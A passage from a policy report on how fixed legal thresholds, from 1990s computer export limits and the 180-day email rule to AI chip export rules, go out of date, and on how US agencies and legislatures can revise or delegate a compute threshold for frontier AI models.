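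Agencies can also leave outdated numbers in place. The Commerce Department's rules exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from one review procedure. From 1998, national security controls did not cover any computer that slow, so the exemption was unnecessary, but the department left the figure in place until 2006 and admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" it.

### Replacing the measure itself

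Raising the threshold could not fix the flaw in MTOPS as a measure, because buyers could link cheap machines into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters of ordinary parts reached 70,000 MTOPS when the licensing threshold was 28,000. Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS had become an outdated and invalid way to decide which computers needed a licence.

The Clinton administration also concluded, in *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (January 2001), that controls on computer hardware were becoming ineffective. It wanted to drop most of them but said that the 1997 act "requires continued use of MTOPS". It asked Congress to repeal the act's notification, waiting and inspection provisions, but in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing them. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the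 original threshold.

Meanwhile, the executive branch had made the notification duty, Congress's safeguard, redundant by following the procedure that Congress wrote. Once the notification and licensing levels were both 85,000 MTOPS, any computer that needed a notice already needed a licence. A rule in the Federal Register (2002) confirmed that the duty had ended in practice on 20 March 2001, a little over three years after it began.

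The unit for measuring computer performance, MTOPS, was replaced in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained that MTOPS could overstate a computer's scientific power by a factor of two because it counted simple operations that cheap multimedia chips performed in bulk. MTOPS also treated off-the-shelf machines much like specialised "vector" supercomputers, which mattered more for national security.

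The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision floating-point operations. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. At the new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and any other machine above 2.5 trillion.

President George W. Bush made this change under the same clause that the Clinton White House had read as requiring MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson had thought Congress might need to approve the change. But the last amendment that Counsel Stack lists is from October 2000, so the executive branch apparently reinterpreted the unchanged clause. The change came more than five years after the White House had called MTOPS inadequate.

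The outdated limit caused exporters paperwork and delay, though it probably didn't affect a large share of their sales. In 2004 China bought about 3 percent of America's exports of computers and components. The effect on security is harder to judge. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) examined 29 computers that Commerce had licensed since 2002 with extensive conditions attached. Under the new limit, 28 of them would have needed no licence. The Defense Department replied that many of those computers were already becoming obsolete, and GAO answered that a computer too old for the department might still be useful to another country's military.

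The Clinton administration and GAO disagreed about the purpose of the performance threshold. Clinton's 1999 report found no level of performance below which computers lacked significant military uses. The administration therefore set the threshold according to which computers it could realistically keep from foreign buyers, while GAO kept asking which ones were dangerous.

### Email older than 180 days

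The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 required police to get a warrant for email that a provider had stored for 180 days or less. A subpoena, or a court order that was easier to get than a warrant, was enough for older messages. People at the time usually downloaded their messages, and providers kept copies only briefly, so it seemed reasonable to treat a message left on a server for six months as abandoned.

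Then storage became cheap. Google launched Gmail in 2004 with a gigabyte of free space, and people began to keep years of private correspondence on companies' servers, where the law gave older messages less protection.

A court acted before Congress did. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 emails from the email provider of Steven Warshak, who ran a herbal supplement company, without getting a warrant. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that this violated the Fourth Amendment, and that the Stored Communications Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed such searches. The court still let prosecutors use the emails because the agents had relied on the statute in good faith.

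The decision bound courts in only four states, but Google, Microsoft and other large providers began to insist on warrants nationwide. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that it saw no principled basis for the 180-day distinction. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to remove it. The Senate never voted on the bill, partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission and other civil regulators, which cannot obtain criminal warrants, wanted an exception. The outdated distinction harmed email users most in the six years between Gmail's launch and the ruling. The statute's text has not changed, but provider practice has mostly protected users since then.

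### The 27.5 mpg car standard

In 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, Congress required each manufacturer's new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon from model year 1985. The law let the Department of Transportation adjust this figure. The department cut it to 26 mpg for 1986 to 1988, when carmakers were struggling to comply, and restored 27.5 for 1990.

The standard stayed there for 21 model years. Engines improved, but manufacturers used much of the gain to make cars heavier and more powerful. Buyers also moved to sport utility vehicles and pickups, which came under a lower standard for light trucks. The department still had the legal power to change the standard, but when it considered tightening the rules in the mid-1990s, Congress barred it from spending any money on new standards and repeated the ban every year through fiscal year 2001.

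Congress finally passed a law in 2007 that required an average of at least 35 mpg across cars and light trucks by 2020. Carmakers, especially those that sold many trucks, had gained from the freeze, and drivers had paid for the extra fuel. The old figure still did some good, because even a standard that has stopped rising can keep companies from making less efficient vehicles. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the fuel economy programme had substantially reduced fuel consumption.

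### The $50 billion bank threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets, including tougher stress tests and a requirement to plan for their own orderly failure. Congress wanted to cover banks whose collapse could endanger the financial system. Mid-sized regional banks complained that they bore the costs of rules meant for Wall Street, and even Barney Frank, who co-wrote the act, came to think the threshold was too low.

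In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve apply the stricter rules to individual banks above $100 billion. Legislators had changed their minds about which banks were dangerous. Adjusting for inflation would have raised the threshold only to about $58 billion, since consumer prices had risen by about 15 percent since 2010.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation first estimated the loss to its insurance fund at $20 billion, which it recovered from other banks. In its own review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed the weaker standards and less assertive supervision that followed the 2018 law. But tougher stress tests might not have helped, because rising interest rates brought the bank down and the Federal Reserve's main scenarios in those years had assumed a recession with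 low rates. It is therefore hard to say whether Congress was right to change the number in 2018.

### A definition that failed without a number

Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 in response to digital tape recorders, which could make perfect copies of music. Manufacturers had to build in a system that blocked copies of copies and pay a royalty on each recorder. In return, consumers could copy music at home for their own use without being sued.

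The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 applied to devices that copied from "digital musical recordings", such as compact discs, which hold little besides sound. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a pocket player that held about an hour of music in the MP3 format. The record companies' trade association sued and lost in the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals in 1999. The court held that the Rio was outside the act because it copied music from a computer's hard drive, which also holds programs and so was not a digital musical recording.

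The association objected that anyone could now escape the law by passing music through a computer. The court accepted that this might be true, but concluded that Congress seemed to have created the loophole deliberately by excluding computers from the act. Congress never closed it. Makers of digital tape recorders still owed royalties for a format that few people bought, while musicians and record companies received nothing under the act from the players that replaced it. The definition had lasted about six years, not much longer than a fixed number would have.

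### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 forbids researchers to keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock had proposed the limit in 1984. A band of cells called the primitive streak appears at around 14 days, and after that an embryo can no longer normally split into twins. Some people therefore see the streak's appearance as the start of an individual. The committee also wanted a limit that was easy to check, which a number of days is.

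The biology behind the 14-day limit on human embryo research has not changed since the limit was set. For 26 years the limit barely affected researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule.

Pressure to extend the 14-day limit on embryo research has grown since it began to restrict what scientists could do. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work, and in 2024 the UK's fertility regulator proposed a new limit of 28 days. Supporters want to study the third and fourth weeks of development, when some miscarriages and birth defects begin. Opponents regard the limit as a promise to the public that would mean little if Parliament extended it as soon as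 scientists could reach it.

The act's definition of an embryo may become inadequate before its numerical limit does. Researchers can now grow embryo-like structures from stem cells, and it is unclear whether the act covers them. In 2024 British scientists and ethicists published a voluntary code for this work.

### Why some numbers lasted longer

These cases are useful for explaining why a fixed number fails, but they can't show how often that happens. People write about a legal number when it causes trouble or lasts unusually long, and statute books contain thousands that do neither. To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to pick numbers from statutes at random and trace what happened to each.

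A moral purpose was not enough to protect a number. The email rule was about privacy, which people valued as much in 2010 as in 1986, but Congress based the number on an assumption about how long providers stored messages. The 14-day limit refers directly to the stage of development that the Warnock committee cared about. MTOPS was a proxy for military usefulness, and people could work around it. Some companies cancelled licence applications and shipped computers below 2,000 MTOPS instead, and buyers built clusters. *Legal Considerations* describes the general problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

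The speed of change also mattered. The MTOPS level rose 95-fold in a little over four years, or almost threefold a year, and home computers still came close to it or passed it. Price changes altered the real value of the bank threshold by about 2 percent a year. The compute used for the largest AI models has grown even faster than the MTOPS level, so a compute threshold resembles the MTOPS level much more than the bank threshold or the 14-day limit.

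The direction and timing of a change to the number depended largely on whom the delay hurt. Computer exporters and regional banks were organised, knew what the outdated number cost them, and got it raised within a few years. Email users and drivers each lost a little and had no comparable lobby, so they had to wait for a court to act or wait decades for a change. If AI follows the same pattern, legislators will hear much more about a threshold that covers too many companies than about one that covers too few. Anthropic's request for a lower compute threshold is an exception, since no computer maker in these cases asked Congress to control more of its exports.

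## Do agencies update the numbers they are allowed to change?

US agencies have left some of these numbers unchanged for decades. Most federal limits on chemicals in workplace air date from 1971. The Environmental Protection Agency did not add a substance to the 1990 list of hazardous air pollutants until 2022. But the Commerce Department replaced its export thresholds for AI chips in October 2023, a year after setting them. It acted under a law that let it skip most of the usual rulemaking procedure.

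### The steps in a federal rule

Suppose Congress let the Commerce Department set the compute threshold in an AI safety law, and the department wanted to lower it from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. Staff would first gather evidence on which models the new threshold would cover and what compliance would cost. The department would then send a draft to the White House office that reviews significant rules, publish the proposal, and invite public comments.

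After reading the comments, the department would revise the rule, answer the main objections, send it to the White House again and publish the final version. A rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days if its economic effects make it "major". Congress can cancel it by passing a joint resolution. Companies harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example if the department ignored important evidence.

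White House review typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. The review also often changes the rule. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 12 rules that went through review and found changes to 10.

An agency can skip the proposal if it finds for "good cause" that asking for comments first would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It then usually issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, of which 128 had no earlier proposal. Of those, 116 were interim final rules, and agencies cited good cause for 82 of them.

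Many of these rules responded to the COVID-19 pandemic, and others carried out changes that Congress had already specified. An agency would find it harder to claim good cause for updating a threshold that had slowly gone out of date. In April 2025 the President issued a memorandum directing agencies to use the good cause exception, where the law allows, to repeal rules without asking for comments. The exception may therefore become more useful for removing parameters than for updating them.

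### How long a rule takes

GAO's 2009 report found that 16 important rules took about four years on average to finish, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The sample was small, and the agencies had kept little data on their own timing. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), by Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours stronger regulation, found an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules, rising to 3.8 for those finished in early 2016. *What Regulatory Ossification*, by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, found a median of 13 months across a wider set of rules.

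A compute threshold can go badly out of date during a slow rulemaking. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold efficiency gain each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the department began a four-year rulemaking would take about 8 × 10^22 when it finished, so the new threshold of 10^25 would already be far too high to cover it.

### Workplace limits from 1971

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits how much of a substance employers may allow in workplace air. Congress let it adopt existing standards without public comment for its first two years. In 1971 it adopted about 425 limits. Most came from rules for government contractors, which were based on 1968 recommendations from a private association of industrial hygienists. The association revises its recommendations every year, but OSHA must complete a full rulemaking to revise a limit.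 By 1988 it had issued only 24 standards for specific substances.

At that rate, OSHA would have needed about 300 years to deal with 428 substances. In 1989 it covered all 428 in one rule, lowering 212 limits, adding 164 and leaving 52 unchanged. It estimated that the rule would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year. Industry groups sued because they thought the rule was too strict or poorly supported. The AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, sued because it thought the rule protected workers too little.

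In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the whole rule. The judges accepted that OSHA could cover many substances in one rulemaking, but held that the evidence had to support each limit separately. Under an earlier Supreme Court decision on benzene, OSHA had to show that existing exposure to a substance posed a significant risk. It also had to show that the new limit would reduce that risk as far as was feasible.

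For most substances, OSHA had summarised a few studies and declared the risk significant without estimating it. Its limit for bismuth telluride appeared to rest on one study, which found almost no effects in animals at several times the permitted concentration. OSHA cited no studies for aluminium welding fumes. Its limit for vinyl bromide, which causes cancer, was instead too weak. OSHA admitted that this limit would still leave 40 extra deaths per 1,000 exposed workers, and explained only that it lacked time for a fuller analysis.

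OSHA also had to show that each affected industry could meet the limits and afford to do so, but it had grouped industries into broad sectors. To decide whether dry cleaners could afford a lower limit on the solvent perchloroethylene, it compared their costs with the sales and profits of a sector that included barbers, funeral homes and photography studios.

The judges wrote that they could "easily believe" OSHA's claim that it had no time to analyse every substance in detail, but that it needed permission from Congress to take a shortcut. According to a notice from OSHA (1993), the agency kept enforcing the new limits while the government considered an appeal, and the court refused a rehearing in October 1992. The government did not take the case to the Supreme Court, so the 1971 limits came back, and Congress never authorised the shortcut.

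GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reviewed 58 significant standards that OSHA had issued since 1981. OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months to issue each one, and 19 years to issue a standard for scaffolds. The fastest, at 15 months, was the 1989 rule that the court threw out. Officials told GAO that the ruling discouraged them from combining many standards again.

### An air pollutant list with one addition

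The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA choose which hazardous air pollutants to regulate. Over the next 20 years, the EPA set standards for seven. Congress responded in 1990 by listing about 190 pollutants in the statute and instructing the EPA to review the list periodically and add to it where appropriate.

The EPA removed chemicals from the list before it added any. After petitions from industry, it removed caprolactam, used to make nylon, in 1996 and the solvent methyl ethyl ketone in 2005. The first addition was 1-bromopropane, a solvent for cleaning metal parts and clothes. The Halogenated Solvents Industry Alliance, a trade group, petitioned for it in 2010, and New York State's environmental agency did the same in 2011. The act gives the EPA 18 months to decide on a petition, but the agency did not grant these until 2020, and it added the chemical in January 2022.

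The trade group had a commercial reason to ask, since its members made competing solvents that were already on the list and the new limit would burden a rival product. The industry usually opposed new limits, and the group had fought OSHA's limit on perchloroethylene in the 1992 case.

The act gives the EPA firmer instructions on standards for pollutants already on the list. The agency must review those standards at least every eight years, and it doesn't have to prove again that each pollutant is dangerous. EPA officials told GAO that clear requirements and deadlines had helped, although too little money and court-imposed deadlines made it hard for the agency to carry out its own plans.

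### Chip thresholds replaced within a year

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it met two thresholds. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992. The second threshold was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which the A100 exactly met.

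By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800. It had the A100's processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. In 2023 Nvidia made the same change to its newer H100 and sold it as the H800. These chips were still very useful for training, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

The department revised the rule in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange test, so any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more on processing power needed a licence, including the A800 and H800. Because companies could have reached the same total with several smaller chips, the department also added a test of performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip that scored as little as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92.

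A lower tier of chips, which began at a score of 2,400 for most designs, was subject to a lighter notification procedure. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368. The revised thresholds also covered one of Nvidia's gaming graphics cards, and the company made a slower version for China. Within months, the new numbers had led to both evasion and unwanted coverage, as the computer thresholds of the 1990s had.

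The department could move quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual requirements to propose rules and take public comment first, and from most lawsuits over its reasoning. It issued both rules as interim final rules and took comments afterwards. Congress had also left the choice of measure to the executive branch, so officials could drop the data-exchange test without asking Congress to amend the law. They could act even sooner on a single company, as in August 2022, weeks before the first rule, when the government wrote to Nvidia that it needed licences to sell the A100 and H100 in China.

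The fast process gave companies no formal chance to point out the weakness in the data-exchange test before it took effect. Even with these powers, the department left the A800 on sale for nearly a year.

### Why agencies leave numbers alone

A single slow rule can't show what caused the delay. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) gives the example of a rule that stalls during White House review but may actually be held up by uncertainty or disagreement inside the agency. Public Citizen found that important rules took twice as long if the agency published an advance notice asking for ideas, but Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that agencies may publish such notices because a rule is already complicated or contentious.

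GAO's interviews at OSHA are more informative because officials and outside experts described the same pressures across many rules. Courts apply a stricter test to OSHA's standards than to most agencies' rules, so staff collect evidence on every industry that uses a substance. Employers can refuse to let staff visit. Some experts said OSHA tried to make its standards invulnerable to legal challenge because it had lost in court. Officials denied that they aimed for "bulletproof" rules, but said the agency was frequently sued.

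OSHA also has few people to do this work. It typically assigned five staff to a new standard, but in the late 1990s it assigned nearly 50 full-time staff and half its economists to a rule on repetitive strain and similar injuries. This delayed other standards, and Congress cancelled the finished rule in 2001.

Industry opposition gives agencies more work, because they must answer each objection in a way that can survive in court. The Cato Institute suggests that OSHA moves slowly because it expects employers to resist almost everything it proposes. OSHA's standard for silica dust, which the agency estimated would save more than 500 lives a year, took more than 19 years.

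An agency that issues a new limit can expect a lawsuit, but usually faces no consequences for keeping the old one. OSHA's statute has no schedule for revising limits, and the agency can drop a project by ceasing to work on it. Outside pressure can get a stalled project moving. OSHA began work on hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen, in 1993, published a proposal only in 2004, after a court had ordered a timetable, and finished in 2006.

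Of the 58 standards, the nine with time frames set by Congress or a court took about four years and seven months, roughly half as long as the others. The deadlines may not explain the whole difference, since Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), the administrative law scholar Pierce says that agencies rarely meet statutory deadlines for issuing rules.

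Some delay is deliberate. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) argues that agencies hurry when Congress, the president and the courts are likely to accept a rule, and wait when they are not.

### Has rulemaking really slowed down?

Many legal scholars believe in "ossification", the theory that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements since the 1970s that agencies can no longer make important rules in a reasonable time. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) tested this on rules that the Department of the Interior proposed and issued from 1950 to 1990. After 1975, the department's yearly output rose by more than half, and the share of proposals that became final rules barely changed, from about 89 to 88 percent. If the theory were right, the department should have issued fewer rules and abandoned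 more proposals.

Pierce replied that ossification affects only high-stakes, controversial rules, of which the government issues about 100 a year, and that most of the Interior rules were not of this kind. The Yackees also counted time only from the published proposal. Pierce cites a study of 90 EPA rules by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, in which the agency spent an average of four years preparing a proposal and only a year and a half finishing the rule.

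| Study | Rules | From start of work to final rule | From proposal to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | 2,718 Interior rules | not measured | mostly under 1 year |
| Wagner, Barnes and Peters | 90 EPA rules | 5.5 years | 1.5 years |
| GAO | 58 OSHA standards | 7.75 years | 3.25 years |
| GAO | 16 important rules | about 4 years | not given |

The figures are compatible, given their different starting points and the different kinds of rule they cover. Pierce goes too far in suggesting that most of the Interior rules really took six to eight years, because that applies the EPA's ratio to much simpler decisions. Pierce concedes that nobody had systematically measured a large sample of important rules. Johnson found in *Ossification's Demise* that the EPA usually finished rules from 2001 to 2005 within two years, but warned that the agency might have been avoiding the contentious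 ones.

Lowering a compute threshold would probably be one of Pierce's high-stakes rules, since it would impose new duties on companies that can afford to fight them. But both sides of this debate mostly study rules that agencies chose to start writing. When a number goes out of date, the larger danger is that the agency never starts revising it, and that would not appear as a delay in these studies.

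The Interior data do include a list that an agency changed often, the Fish and Wildlife Service's list of endangered species. In the 1980s the Service regularly proposed more than 50 rules a year, and by the end of the decade most of them concerned endangered species. The law requires the agency to answer the same question about each species, lets anyone petition for a listing and, since 1982, has set short deadlines for a decision. The agency must decide on scientific evidence, without weighing the economic cost.

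### Are legislatures any slower?

No study cited here measures how often legislatures amend technical numbers in general, but the federal minimum wage is one such number with a long record. Congress set it in 1938 and had passed nine laws raising it by 2007, about one every seven years and eight months. OSHA took almost exactly as long, on average, to complete a standard. The two figures measure different things, since OSHA can work on several standards at once, but they don't suggest that delegation alone makes a number much easier to change.

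Comparing how long successful bills and rules took would make Congress look faster than it is. A bill that doesn't pass within a two-year Congress dies, and its supporters must start again, while an agency can keep working on a rule through several presidencies. The average time for enacted bills therefore looks short, and it leaves out the many bills that failed.

Legislatures tend to act rarely but can change a lot at once. In 1990 Congress listed more than 25 times as many air pollutants as the EPA had regulated in two decades. Congress did not have to estimate each pollutant's risk or show that every industry could afford the controls. It then left additions to the EPA, which made none for 31 years.

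### When agencies used the power

The agencies that changed their numbers most readily had to do little to justify the changes. The Commerce Department did not have to defend its chip thresholds against the objections that defeated OSHA, and the Fish and Wildlife Service could leave costs out of its decisions. But an easy procedure was not always enough, since the European Commission has a workable procedure for amending the AI Act's 10^25 threshold and has not used it.

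An update also needed someone who wanted it and could press for it. The White House treated China's access to AI chips as a national security problem, and the A800 gave officials a plain example of a failed threshold. In the 1990s, computer makers pressed presidents to raise export limits. Unions represented workers exposed to hundreds of different chemicals, but unions and employers wanted opposite changes, and both sued.

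Deadlines can make up for weak political interest, as they partly did at OSHA, if someone is willing to sue when an agency misses them. The EPA must review its pollutant list "periodically," which gives a court much less to enforce.

A US agency with power over a domestic compute threshold would probably have to follow the full rulemaking procedure, unless Congress exempted it. Raising the threshold would then be easier than lowering it. Companies released from a duty have no reason to sue, and members of the public might struggle to prove that a higher threshold had injured them personally, as federal courts require. Companies newly covered by a lower threshold would have a reason to sue and legal standing to do so.

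## How much may a US legislature delegate?

Congress may let an agency define "frontier model" and revise the definition later, as long as the statute expressly gives the agency that power and explains what the definition is for. If Congress leaves the term vague, a court will decide what it means, and if Congress gives no guidance at all, a court could strike the delegation down. Congress can cancel the agency's updates only by passing a law. State constitutions govern delegation by state legislatures, and some are stricter than the federal constitution.

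### Ambiguous terms after Loper Bright

From 1984 to 2024, a rule from the *Chevron* case favored federal agencies in disputes over vague words in the statutes they administered. A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the point. If it hadn't, the judge had to accept any "permissible" reading by the agency, even if the judge would have read the words differently.

The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). It held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs federal rulemaking, requires judges to decide for themselves what a law means. The Court reasoned that an ambiguity is not a delegation, because Congress may have left it by accident. Judges may still find an agency's expertise persuasive, but they no longer have to accept its reading of an ambiguous law.

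Congress can still expressly direct an agency to define a term, and judges then check only that the agency stayed within the limits of its power and gave sound reasons. The Supreme Court cited a wage law that exempts certain paid companions and leaves the terms to be "defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites a federal pesticide law under which a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the EPA declares to be one.

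A dispute over electric motors shows the difference. In 1992 Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", which it defined as general-purpose motors built in a "two-digit frame number series" under a 1987 industry publication. The frame number is the distance in inches from the centre of the shaft to the bottom of the motor's feet, multiplied by 16. In 2010 the department set standards for motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' association that issued the publication sued, arguing that its specifications for small motors stopped at 1 horsepower. The department replied that manufacturers' own catalogues advertised two-digit-frame motors of up to 3 horsepower as general-purpose.

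In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011), the Fourth Circuit ruled for the department because its reading of the statute was permissible. But Congress had never told the department to define the motors at issue, so a court hearing the dispute for the first time today would adopt whichever reading it found best. According to *Legal Considerations*, the department could still argue that its power to set standards implied a power to define the motors, but it would be less likely to win. If Congress had written "as defined by the Secretary", the association would have had to show that the department's definition was unreasonable or outside its powers.

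The Fourth Circuit agreed with both sides that it would have to strike down the whole rule if the larger motors fell outside the definition, because the department had included those motors when it calculated the energy savings. An agency that stretched the definition of "frontier model" to cover a few doubtful cases could lose its entire rule in the same way.

An agency with express power to set a number can still exceed that power. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit threw out an Energy Department rule on how to count electric cars toward fuel economy standards. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025), which campaigns for smaller government, the court repeatedly cited *Loper Bright* in holding that one factor in the formula exceeded the department's authority.

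Lawyers disagree about how much discretion *Loper Bright* leaves to agencies. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025) describe readers who found more room for discretion in two key paragraphs than in the rest of the opinion. Notice & Comment, a Yale Journal on Regulation blog, examined the authorities cited in the delegation passage and found less guidance than lawyers had hoped for. A drafter's safest course is to copy wording the Court has already approved.

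### Major questions

An agency that claims a great deal of power may need more than a plausible reading of a statute. *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) concerned a 2015 rule designed to cut coal's share of US electricity from 38 percent to 27 percent by 2030. The EPA relied on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act that let it base emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction". It had previously taken this to mean measures that made each plant run more cleanly, but in 2015 it counted a shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power as a "system".

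The Supreme Court held that such a consequential claim needed "clear congressional authorization" and that one vague word did not supply it. The Court was also suspicious because Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme. This approach, the major questions doctrine, affects how judges read a statute, so Congress can satisfy it by writing more clearly.

*Legal Considerations* applies the doctrine to a hypothetical licensing law for frontier models. Congress lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set and update the "technical conditions" that define a frontier model. The bureau uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a powerful new kind of system that needs little compute. A sceptical court might hold that Congress had not clearly authorised the bureau to license a new part of the industry using a less objective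 test.

The longer the bureau had relied on compute alone, the more its change would resemble the EPA's. The duties attached to the definition would also matter. A rule that made a dozen more companies publish safety plans would hardly raise a major question, but one that decided which companies could sell AI at all might.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that a 1977 emergency law allowing the President to "regulate" imports did not authorise tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, while the others thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. The three dissenters argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. A future government might use the same argument to defend AI rules as national security measures.

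Chief Justice Roberts observed that when Congress had delegated tariff powers before, it explicitly mentioned duties and limited them, in one case to 15 percent for 150 days. A drafter could do the same for a compute threshold by stating that an agency may change it and by how much.

### The nondelegation doctrine

Even a clearly worded delegation can be unconstitutional. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine a court can strike down a statute that hands that power to someone else. Since 1928 the test has been whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency.

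The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for delegating too much legislative power, both in 1935. One let the President ban shipments of certain petroleum products but didn't specify when or why he should. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries with almost no standards to guide him.

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), an advocacy group challenged the charges that telecommunications companies pay to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress had set no rate or cap. The Supreme Court upheld the charges by six votes to three, because Congress had identified who should benefit and what kinds of service qualified, and had allowed the agency to collect only a "sufficient" amount.

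The Supreme Court refused to require a numerical limit. It pointed out that a law letting the agency raise any sum up to $5 trillion would contain a number but still give the agency almost unlimited power. By the same reasoning, letting an agency choose any threshold from 10^20 to 10^30 operations would provide little guidance unless Congress also explained the threshold's purpose.

The Court did not object to Congress describing the subsidised service as an "evolving level" that the agency would reset as technology advanced. If Congress had instead promised a landline in every home, the programme would have become obsolete long ago. Supporters of a delegated AI definition could make almost the same argument.

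Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. The Supreme Court contrasted actions that affect the entire economy with narrow technical matters, such as defining a "country elevator" for storing grain. A definition of "frontier model" could fall at either end of that range, depending on what companies must do once it covers them.

Critics of broad delegation had hoped for a stricter test, and four justices had shown interest in one by 2019, but the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* points out that the Court did not adopt one. Notice & Comment suggests that the Court lost interest because ending *Chevron* and developing the major questions doctrine had already dealt with most of the majority's concerns. That seems likely, although three justices still wanted a stricter rule for taxes in 2025.

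### Why Congress cannot keep a veto

Congress used to delegate powers and keep a veto over how officials exercised them. By 1983 nearly 200 statutory provisions let one or both houses, or sometimes a committee, cancel an executive decision without the President's agreement.

One of these provisions concerned deportation. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives then overruled the judge by a resolution that neither the Senate nor the President approved. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House could not do this. Its resolution changed a person's legal rights, so it was legislation, and the Constitution requires legislation to pass both houses and go to the President.

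A clause that let the Senate reject a new compute threshold by resolution would fail for the same reason, although the European Parliament has this kind of power over the Commission's updates. Congress can make an agency report an update and wait before applying it, as it made the President do for computer exports in 1997. Congress can also cancel the update by joint resolution, but the President may veto that, and an administration that has just issued a threshold will usually defend it. Congress could therefore delegate the power with one President's support and later need two-thirds of each house to overrule another President's use of it. Roberts made a similar point in *Learning Resources* when he wrote that, on the government's reading of the emergency law, only a veto-proof majority could have restrained the President's tariffs.

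Justice White, dissenting in *Chadha*, warned that Congress would now face a bad choice between trying to write laws detailed enough for every circumstance and surrendering policymaking to agencies.

### State legislatures

These federal doctrines don't control how a state legislature delegates to a state agency. California's test comes from *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), in which the state's Supreme Court upheld a local measure that tied firefighters' pay to wages in Los Angeles. Under this test, the legislature must decide fundamental policy questions itself and give adequate direction for carrying out its decisions. It may leave the rest to others if there are safeguards against abuse.

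SB 1047 would probably have passed this test, because it told the agency which harms to target and what to consider.

Florida is stricter. In *Askew v. Cross Key Waterways* (1978), its Supreme Court struck down a law that let a state commission designate "areas of critical state concern" for special land-use controls. The law listed the kinds of environmental and historical resources that could justify a designation but set no priorities among them, which left the basic policy choice to the commission. The court noted that legislators could pick the areas themselves or ratify an agency's recommendations. The second option is much like SB 53's arrangement for the definition of a frontier model. In 2018, Florida's voters amended the state constitution to bar judges from deferring to an agency's reading of a statute.

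Unlike Congress, some state legislatures can reject an agency's rule without the chief executive's approval. Idaho's voters wrote this power into the state constitution in 2016.

### Three draft clauses

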